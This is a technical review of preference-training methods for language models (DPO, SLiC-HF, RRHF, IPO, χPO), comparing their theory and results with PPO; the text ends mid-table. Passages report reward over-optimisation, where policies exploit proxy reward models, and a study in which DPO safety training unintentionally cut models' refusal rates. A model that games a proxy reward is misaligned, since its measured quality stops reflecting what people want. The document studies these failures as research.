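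Across 17 requirements for individual texts, Ziegler and colleagues' version of PPO satisfied the requirements slightly more often than distributional control, but it was much less stable and its texts were less varied. When the requirement was a very positive tone, two sentences made up nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 texts sampled from the PPO policy. Distributional control raised the share of biographies about women from 7 percent to about 36 percent, well short of the 50 percent target.

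Distributional control thus had an exact target, public code and some advantages over PPO in its own tests. It did not need a critic, but it kept the slow sampling loop. Korbak and colleagues later used its mathematical connection with reinforcement learning to borrow a standard technique for reducing noise, which here means subtracting a multiple of Z from each weight. They reported that the change gave better results, made training more stable with small batches and reduced the number of samples needed. Their theory therefore improved the training method, but the method still relied on slow sampling.

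### KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used the same formula to explain why RLHF has a KL penalty. In their account, the reference model is the prior distribution, e^(r/β) is the evidence used to update it, and the best policy is the updated distribution.

They argue that without the penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The language model could then write only one thing, which nobody wants. They also argue that distributional control gets results comparable to RLHF even though it is not equivalent to maximising a reward. They conclude that closeness to a target distribution accounts for RLHF's success, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for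 the problem.

This account separates two ways training can go wrong: the target distribution may poorly describe what people want, or the policy may fail to reach it. It also covers methods without training, such as generating several responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley admit that it offers "limited guidance for design choices". It also did not explain Anthropic researchers' earlier finding that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

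Alignment theorists did take up the idea. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), about the risks of models that predict text, describes the equivalence as a useful fact about fine-tuning. It also questions how relevant the result is in practice, because an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

The Bayesian reading reinterprets a procedure that developers were already running, so they could not adopt it as they could DPO. Its limited effect on training is therefore weak evidence of whether developers value proofs. Still, the formula, a proof and an appealing interpretation were all public about a year before DPO, and they did not lead anyone to drop reinforcement learning.

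### SLiC-HF

Two methods from the spring of 2023 took the opposite route and simplified training without using the formula. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, a paper from Google, adapted an earlier technique for text generation to human preferences. Their loss for each preference pair is

max( 0, δ − log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x) ) − w · log π(y_good|x)

The first term raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one until the gap in log-probability reaches δ. Here δ is 1, so the chosen response has to become about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term, with weight w, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a good answer. It keeps the policy near its starting point without a reference model in memory.

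Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. The direct version trains the policy on human-labelled pairs and is even lighter than DPO because it uses only one network. In the sample-and-rank version, the fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each Reddit post, and a ranking model with 11 billion parameters compares them in a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs. This happens before training, so the processors can generate the summaries in parallel. The researchers estimate that both versions need a quarter of PPO's memory for model weights during training.

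According to the ranking model, the starting policy's summaries beat human-written ones 45 percent of the time. The direct version raised this to 83 percent and the sample-and-rank version to 86 percent. The 86 percent is probably inflated, since the same ranking model had chosen that version's training pairs. A more serious problem was that the direct version's summaries kept getting longer throughout training. The researchers used the ranking model to pick the checkpoint that scored 83 percent, so in practice they still used a separate scorer.

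Zhao and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training pairs, which other models had written. The loss may also have contributed. If a chosen response has 40 tokens, a rejected one has 30, and each token has a log-probability of −1, the totals are −40 and −30. The first term of the loss then starts at 11, and training pushes hard towards the longer response. DPO measures both responses against the reference model, so the same two responses start with equal scores. If this explanation is right, the derivation of DPO led to a useful comparison that a researcher simplifying by intuition could easily leave out, although responses can still grow longer under DPO.

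Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so they compared their 770-million-parameter policy with existing summaries from a six-billion-parameter PPO model that OpenAI had trained. Human raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries 66 percent of the time when a ranking model had selected its training pairs. When a conventional reward model had selected them, the rate was 56 percent, which was not a statistically significant preference. The smaller policy's summaries were also a few words longer, and controlling for length removed most of its advantage. Zhao and colleagues included only the sample-and-rank version in this comparison, so human raters did not compare the version most like DPO with PPO.

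### RRHF

A month earlier, researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University had proposed a similar method. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank several responses to each prompt and train the policy to put them in the same order. They score response i by its average log-probability per token:

s_i = log π(y_i|x) / length(y_i)

The loss adds a penalty for every pair that the policy has in the wrong order, along with supervised fine-tuning on the best response:

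Σ max( 0, s_i − s_j ) − log π(y_best|x), summed over pairs in which response i has the lower reward

Dividing by length removes the disadvantage of long responses. The method has no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue informally that sampling the responses before training makes one unnecessary.

In the main experiments, a reward model ranked six responses to each prompt, four from the starting model and two from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Sampling took four to six hours on eight processors, and training took about the same time. A run that sampled during training instead took about 30 hours. The researchers added only 30 lines of code to a supervised fine-tuning program.

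RRHF roughly matched PPO. Starting from Alpaca, an open model with seven billion parameters, both methods reached an average reward of −1.03, and RRHF reached −0.96 with a different way of sampling. In 100 human comparisons, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. The PPO runs used settings from a public software library, so more tuning might have improved their results. Choosing the best of four responses from the starting model gave an average reward of −0.97, so Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as learning to imitate the best of its samples. This suggests that the quality of those samples limits how far RRHF can improve a model.

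### What DPO had that the others lacked

| Method | Sampling | Separate scorer | Relation to the RLHF objective | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional control (2020) | Throughout training | Yes, to measure features | Target of the same form | Released |
| RRHF (April 2023) | Before training | Yes, in the main experiments | No proof | Released |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (May 2023) | Before training | Yes | No proof | The paper mentions none |
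| SLiC-HF, direct (May 2023) | None | Only to pick the checkpoint | No proof | The paper mentions none |
| DPO (May 2023) | None | No | Same optimum, under assumptions | Released |

Cancelling the constant gave DPO an advantage over distributional control, but not over SLiC-HF or RRHF, whose losses never contained one. DPO needs no sampling or separate scorer, which made it simpler than every method in the table except the direct version of SLiC-HF. The 2023 methods also came out too close together for timing to explain why DPO spread more. Zhao and colleagues posted the SLiC-HF paper on 17 May, and DPO followed later that month. Timing may matter more for distributional control, which came out two years before ChatGPT, when fewer developers wanted a cheaper form of RLHF.

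Lambert calls SLiC-HF technically the first modern direct alignment algorithm and says it did not catch on because of a combination of factors, which he does not list. RRHF came earlier, so he presumably excludes methods that rely on a reward model. He thinks DPO's most important effect was to lower the barrier to experimenting. The direct version of SLiC-HF also offered a low barrier and needed one fewer network than DPO, so this can't be the whole reason that DPO spread further.

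The remaining differences are the derivation, the released code and the results. The DPO paper showed that a simple loss could optimise the RLHF objective exactly, at a time when RLHF was known as the method behind ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues could claim only that their method was competitive on Reddit summaries. This fits the idea that a derivation makes people trust a simplification. But DPO also had experiments on three tasks and no reported problem with runaway length, so developers who cared only about results also had reason to prefer it.

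The Zephyr team trained their model with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose sets of rated responses also suit RRHF. They could have run RRHF on this data without sampling or a reward model, and without the reference model that DPO requires. Ease of use can therefore hardly explain why they chose DPO over RRHF, though they may have known DPO better or expected it to work better.

There are few cases, and each differs from DPO in several ways, so no comparison isolates the effect of the proof. The evidence on adoption is also uneven. Lambert says that SLiC-HF did not catch on, but the only evidence that RRHF and distributional control spread less is that they don't appear in his list of popular models, which covers users of DPO and its variants. The inventors' motives are clearer, because three teams proposed replacements for PPO within two months and all three gave its complexity as a reason.

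## Whether DPO's proof of equivalence holds in real training

DPO's derivation was one of the few things that set it apart from SLiC-HF and RRHF, so it matters whether the proven equivalence holds in real training. Researchers have examined this closely since 2024 and have mostly found that it doesn't.

### What the theorem assumes

Rafailov and colleagues' theorem covers only which preferences DPO can represent. Their broader claim, that DPO optimises the RLHF objective exactly, needs further assumptions. If all the assumptions in the table hold, DPO's loss is lowest at π\*, the best policy for the RLHF objective under the labelers' true reward.

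| Assumption | What it requires | How real training differs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry preferences | The difference between two scores determines how often labelers prefer one response | Labelers' preferences can run in circles, and some datasets have no labelers |
| Expressive policy | The network can produce any distribution over responses | A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses |
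| Coverage | The reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, and comparisons link all the responses to a prompt | Most datasets have one pair or a few pairs per prompt |
| Exact optimisation | Training finds the lowest value of the loss, with unlimited data | Developers stop after a limited time on a finite dataset |

Some later accounts state these conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, introduces DPO with the condition that one optimises over all possible policies.

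The earlier example with three responses shows why coverage matters. Suppose labelers compare only A and B. DPO's loss is then lowest when A is about 4.5 times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. The best policy gives C a probability of 0.471, but policies that give it 0.01 or 0.99 have the same loss. If C were an insult instead of the best response, nothing in the data would stop the policy from writing it almost every time. The probability the policy gives C depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

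In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues call the equivalence of DPO and RLHF "folklore". They point out that the equivalence requires the implicit reward to be correct for every response, but supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average over responses like those in the training data.

### When chosen responses become less likely

DPO's loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose the policy starts with log-probabilities of −20 for the chosen response and −22 for the rejected one, and training moves these to −24 and −40. The gap grows from 2 to 16, and with β at 0.1 the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22. But the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely, and the rejected one about 66 million times. Responses outside the pair have gained the probability that these two lost.

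Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Whether it does harm depends on where the probability goes. In the three-response example, the best policy lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.433 even though A usually beats B, because C is better than either. Song and colleagues argue more generally that if the data doesn't contain the best response, a policy that generalises well should take probability away from both responses in the pair.

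Razin and colleagues trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each word, and DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

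The same thing happened in safety training. The researchers tried to raise the refusal rates of two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Following the original DPO recipe, they sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result, because the labels favored only refusal.

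For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and some of the probability moved to answers that complied. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similarly the model represents two responses, and training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity raised refusal rates. Adding a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, as Meta did for Llama 3, also kept refusal rates from dropping but raised them less.

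This failure is serious for anyone who took the equivalence as a guarantee of safe training, but less alarming for general chat models. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models' scores on general tests, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Their theory also explains the failure and leads to a practical remedy, a way to choose training data without changing DPO's loss.

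### DPO against PPO

The original experiments favoured DPO over PPO, but two larger comparisons in 2024 found the opposite. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses, a reward model or another checker labels them, and DPO training starts again on the new pairs.

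| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score in the same test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's responses 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent, with ties in the rest. The gap was much wider on competition programming, where the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. That test was also the furthest from ordinary preference training, because PPO's reward came from running the programs rather than from a learned reward model, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset.

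Both methods needed a lot of work to reach these results. In the safety test, the first DPO run produced safe responses only 55.4 percent of the time. The researchers raised this by fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset and by discarding pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. PPO was just as sensitive to training details. On the introductory programming problems, the first PPO version solved 18.0 percent, less than half the starting model's score. It reached 44.4 percent after they rescaled the estimates that guide each update, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model toward the policy. A team that ran PPO without these changes could reasonably have concluded that DPO was the better method.

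Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on the same data. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 and used five preference datasets, training directly on each one with DPO and training a reward model for PPO on the same pairs. They averaged the results of 11 tests by category. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

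The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Among the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, so a developer with limited time would have gained more from finding a better dataset than from switching to PPO.

DPO's shortfall against PPO therefore ranges from less than a point on a broad set of tests to complete failure on hard programming problems. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because PPO differs from DPO in its optimiser, its reward model and its use of fresh responses.

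### Coverage as an explanation

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises DPO's loss. In their example, the reference model writes two responses with probability 0.5 each and never writes a third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. One policy that minimises DPO's loss writes the third response 90 percent of the time. RLHF can't produce that policy because its KL penalty is infinite for writing a response the reference model never writes.

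This example breaks the theorem's own condition that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. A real language model does meet that condition, but many of its probabilities are so close to zero that the condition offers little protection. Song and colleagues worked out how much protection it gives. Let J be a policy's score on the RLHF objective, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. Up to a constant factor, they proved that

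J(π\*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ C_global · √ε

J(π\*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ C_local · √ε

C_global is the largest ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all responses and all policies, including a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely response. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−470 under the reference model. C_global is therefore at least 10^470, and the bound for DPO, though true, is of no practical use.

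C_local is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Only these policies matter for RLHF because its penalty applies to the responses that the policy generates. If the policy drifts towards strange responses, training samples some of them and penalizes them. DPO's β affects only the responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift elsewhere without a penalty.

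The argument for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range. Otherwise, the reward model could give an unfamiliar response an enormous score, and RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers can enforce the range by clipping or rescaling the scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. Song and colleagues also warn that C_local can be very large, so RLHF's guarantee, though better than DPO's, may still be weak.

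They tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on new, unlabelled responses from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this hybrid method, HyPO, raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than published PPO results on the same task, so limiting drift explains only part of the difference between DPO and PPO. HyPO also brings back the slow sampling that DPO removed.

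### Policies that cannot express the right reward

Better coverage alone would not restore the equivalence. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops only the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution. DPO is misspecified when no setting of the network's weights produces an implicit reward that matches the labelers' reward. Training then finds the closest match, and which match is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

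The example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. The policy can make the second response more likely only by making the first one less likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first has the higher reward, so DPO raises θ to fit those comparisons. With β at 1, θ ends up near 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited data, labelers who fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and a reference model that covers every response equally.

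A separate reward model can give each response its own score, so with enough data it would learn all three rewards even if comparisons with the second response were rare. Reinforcement learning would then lower θ and raise the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss with extra variables that provide some of this freedom to score responses separately. They report that it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

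The example uses a policy with one adjustable number, which is much cruder than a language model with billions of weights. It proves that DPO can reduce reward under ideal conditions, but not that this happens often. It also shows that the weak point of the equivalence is built into DPO's design, because the simplification depends on using one network as both policy and reward model.

### Why fresh responses help

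Methods that train a reward model and sample responses from the policy, as PPO does, usually do better than DPO, although both learn about human preferences from the same pairs. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on those pairs can't contain more information about the labelers than the pairs do, and the sampled responses add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that, with any amount of data, the two approaches should lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the network can represent the best policies and optimisation is exact.

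They then tested the prediction by using DPO's loss both offline and online. The offline version trained on human preferences for Reddit summaries. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. Both versions used identical settings, and the researchers had spent a long time tuning the offline version. GPT-4o still preferred the online version's summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

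Three of these researchers had worked on the coverage analysis but now argued that coverage could be only part of the answer, because both versions used the same form of regularisation. They also tested whether extra samples make the optimum easier to find. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which counts against that idea.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good summaries are often easier to recognise than to produce, so a network may need fewer examples to learn to judge them than to write them. Online training first learns a reward model to judge outputs, then searches only among policies that score well under it. DPO searches for a good policy directly, among a much larger set of candidates. In line with this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the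 policy. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Most of their tests used one task and fairly small models, so the size of the effect on other tasks and larger models is uncertain. If they are right, the reward model that DPO removed was useful even though it added no information.

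Later evidence partly supports this. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments on why iterative DPO beats offline DPO and identified the separate preference model as a key factor. Zhang then proposed a method that trains such a model first and transfers its judgments to the policy. This method keeps DPO's offline training but brings back the separate model that DPO had removed.

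Online DPO does not always outperform offline DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), which covers preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper's explanation is that online training kept exploiting the biases of an outside reward model, whereas offline training used that model only once, to label the data. Online training thus depends on a judge that stays reliable as the policy changes.

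### Why use of DPO continued

By the middle of 2024, researchers had published a proof that DPO needs stronger conditions than RLHF and experiments in which PPO did better, but developers kept using DPO. The clearest case is the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers took part in the comparison where PPO scored 0.7 points higher. Later that year, the institute released Tülu 3, which used DPO for preference training, and it used DPO again for Olmo 3 in 2025. These researchers can't have chosen DPO in the belief that it would give the same results as PPO.

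Cost remained a reason to use DPO in new settings. *OffSeeker* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning when training an agent for long research tasks. A language model scored several attempts at each task, and the agent was trained on about 21,000 preference pairs built from the best and worst attempts.

This is evidence against the idea that the guarantee kept DPO in use. If developers had relied on the equivalence, many of them should have returned to PPO or switched to repaired versions such as HyPO when it failed to hold. None of the later models with a DPO stage described earlier used HyPO, although too little information is public to tell how widely developers tried it.

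A defender of the theorem can reply that an approximate equivalence was still a good reason to try DPO. In 2023, a developer could choose among several losses that took little compute, with little evidence about any of them. DPO was a sensible candidate because it was known to have the right optimum under ideal conditions, and testing it took little effort. Developers could also look to the theorem's assumptions for ways to improve the method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed safety data with responses from the model itself, the share of safe responses rose from 71.8 to 86.7 percent after one round and to 99.7 percent after two. Meta took a similar approach by repeatedly collecting preferences on its latest models.

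This reply is reasonable, but it limits the proof's role to helping developers choose what to test, and they needed it less once they had their own results. The recipes for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 even depart from the theorem's conditions by pairing a large model's responses with a small one's. There is also little direct evidence that the first adopters reasoned from the theorem, since the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams gave practical reasons for choosing DPO.

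## IPO and chi-squared preference optimization: stronger guarantees for a one-line change

HyPO repaired part of DPO's theory by bringing back the sampling that DPO had removed, so its lack of documented users is weak evidence of how much developers value a better proof. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) are fairer tests of whether guarantees drive adoption, because each mainly changes the last line of DPO's code. If guarantees do drive adoption, these methods should have displaced DPO.

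### Why β can stop restraining DPO

IPO comes from Google DeepMind. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, began with an objective that covers several methods at once:

maximise E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′, given x) ) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here y is a response from the policy and y′ is a response from the source of the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it sets how much a given probability of y beating y′ is worth.

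Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), gives RLHF and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(x, y) minus a number that doesn't depend on y, so the best policy is the same as RLHF's. Azar and colleagues also proved that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, provided some finite reward function fits the data best.

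That condition often fails, because log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3. If labelers always prefer A to B, the log-odds are infinite and no finite difference in reward is large enough, so the best policy never produces B, whatever the value of β.

Small samples can make preferences look certain when they aren't. If 80 percent of labelers prefer A, three randomly chosen labelers will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so training keeps pushing the gap wider.

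Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because reward models underfit. Developers regularise these models, which keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty still works. DPO removed the reward model and, with it, this accidental protection.

### The IPO loss

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its plain probability of winning. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. Let w(y) be the chance that y beats a random response from the data source. The algebra behind DPO then gives, for the best policy,

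log( π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) = ( w(A) − w(B) ) / β

Nobody knows w(A) or w(B), but Azar and colleagues proved that recorded preferences can stand in for them. Let h be the left-hand side of the formula for the policy in training, with the chosen response as A and the rejected one as B. Each preference pair supplies two training examples. Read in one order, the first response won, which counts as 1 and makes the target for h equal to 1/β. Read in the other order, the first response lost, which counts as 0 and makes the target 0. The sum of the squared errors, (h − 1/β)² + h², is lowest halfway between the targets, so the loss simplifies to

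( h − 1/(2β) )²

In the code shown earlier for DPO, only the last line changes:

```
loss = ((policy_gap - reference_gap - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2).mean()
```

With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e⁵ (about 148) times what they were under the reference model. Widening the gap further increases the loss.

The difference from DPO is easiest to see when a prompt has only two possible responses. The table gives h at each method's optimum for β = 0.1.

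| Labelers who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The same β also lets the model move very different distances from the reference model under the two methods. A developer who changes the line of code therefore has to find a new β, and settings from a working DPO recipe may not carry over.

Azar and colleagues proved that IPO's loss has a single minimum, which is the best policy for their objective. The proof doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, one of DPO's doubtful assumptions, but it still requires another, that the data source covers the same responses as the reference model.

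Their experiments used artificial problems with two to four possible responses. In one of them, the dataset ranked A above B, B above C, and A above C, once each. DPO learned to always choose A at every value of β, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. The researchers left tests on language models to future work. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, also mentions only a synthetic experiment as evidence that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting.

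### Over-optimisation with and without a reward model

When training improves a proxy for quality, quality itself often rises for a while and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model supplied the labels instead. The researchers trained a second reward model on those labels, optimised against it, and tracked the gold model's score.

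DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, using seven values of β for each. With all three methods, GPT-4's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. A formula from Gao and colleagues' work described the curve well:

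quality = d · ( a − b · log d )

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With small values of β, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data.

At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other two methods and over-optimised less, and the largest model showed little or no decline. This is evidence from real language models that DPO has the weakness described in IPO's theory. Rafailov was also first author of the original DPO paper, so he had no obvious reason to favour IPO.

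But the same experiments found a clear relation between β and the final KL divergence for every method, including DPO, even though the analysis of deterministic preferences might suggest that β has no effect there. One reason is that DPO's updates shrink as the gap h grows. When β·h reaches 5, a pair's weight in the gradient is less than 0.01, which happens at a gap of 5 if β is 1, but only at a gap of 50 if β is 0.1. Azar and colleagues' result describes where DPO would end up after unlimited training, and developers stop long before that.

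IPO shared DPO's problem of moving probability to responses that were not in the data. All three methods did this in a small artificial task with a single preference pair.

### From the chi-squared penalty to χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the data cover few responses, and that a better method could avoid much of this over-optimisation using the same data.

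Suppose a policy always writes a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), so it is only 13.8. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, which is one million. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages the policy much more strongly from relying on responses that the data probably contain no information about.

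Huang and colleagues wanted to use this penalty without training a reward model, so they needed a version of DPO's derivation. The derivation fails for the chi-squared penalty alone because the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Adding the KL penalty back solves this problem. With both penalties, the reward satisfies

r(x, y) = β · φ( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z

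Comparing two responses cancels the last term, as in DPO. The χPO loss is therefore DPO's loss with φ in place of the logarithm and a limit on the size of the difference between the two implicit rewards. A researcher probably wouldn't have guessed that adding the ratio to its logarithm would help, so the derivation was useful for finding the loss.

The change matters most for responses that become much more probable. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, DPO's best policy can make a response up to about 485 million times as likely as before, while χPO's can make it at most roughly 20 times as likely.

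An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of a wrong guess about an unseen response. In one version of it, the reference model gives four responses these probabilities:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The preference data include neither the best response nor the bad one, and the learned reward does not distinguish them correctly. With β at 0.1, DPO produces the bad response 94 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With the same learned reward and β, χPO produces the bad response 26 percent of the time, and the average rises to 0.36.

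DPO does much better here with a larger β. When β is 0.5, it writes the bad response 17 percent of the time and its average reward is about 0.33. Huang and colleagues prove that tuning β is not enough in general, because a value that prevents over-optimisation can also keep DPO from learning what the data do show. But in a case this small, a developer who tried a few values would lose little by staying with DPO.

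### What single-policy concentrability promises

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any other policy one might want, called the comparator π. Let C be the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the comparator's responses. C equals 1 when the comparator is the reference model, and it grows as the comparator gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely writes.

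A method has single-policy concentrability if the amount of data it needs depends on C for the comparator policy alone. Such a method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy, which is why the bound in the previous section was useless.

The main theorem for χPO states that, with probability 1 − δ and a suitable β,

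J(comparator) − J(trained policy) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √( C · log( |Π| / δ ) / n ), up to a constant factor

J is now the average true reward, without a KL penalty, and n is the number of preference pairs. R is the largest possible reward, V limits the differences between implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound on the shortfall. Since the reference model has a C of 1, the theorem also implies that, with enough data, training can't make the policy much worse than its starting point. DPO's equivalence result doesn't guarantee this.

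The bound is more useful for showing how error depends on coverage than for estimating the size of the error. Counting the possible settings of a seven-billion-parameter network with 16 bits per weight gives a log |Π| of about 78 billion. With 64,000 preference pairs and C at 1, the square root alone is then more than 1,000, although the shortfall can never exceed R. A finer measure of the network's complexity would give a smaller number, but the factor e^(2R) would remain. Huang and colleagues say this factor is inherent in the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier work.

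The theorem also has assumptions that developers can't easily check or that they often ignore:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- Both responses in every pair come from the reference model, which was not true of Zephyr's data.
- The best β depends on C and on the true reward, neither of which a developer knows. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this value from data. They offer a choice of β that doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of its square root.

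Because of the first assumption, one cannot simply combine χPO's guarantee with IPO's generality. Huang and colleagues proved that without Bradley-Terry or a similar restriction, no offline method can achieve single-policy concentrability for all preferences. For general preferences, they propose an iterative version of χPO whose guarantee requires broader coverage.

### χPO on a language model

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model, in experiments they call preliminary. They used the same learning rate for both and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with a baseline.

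| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
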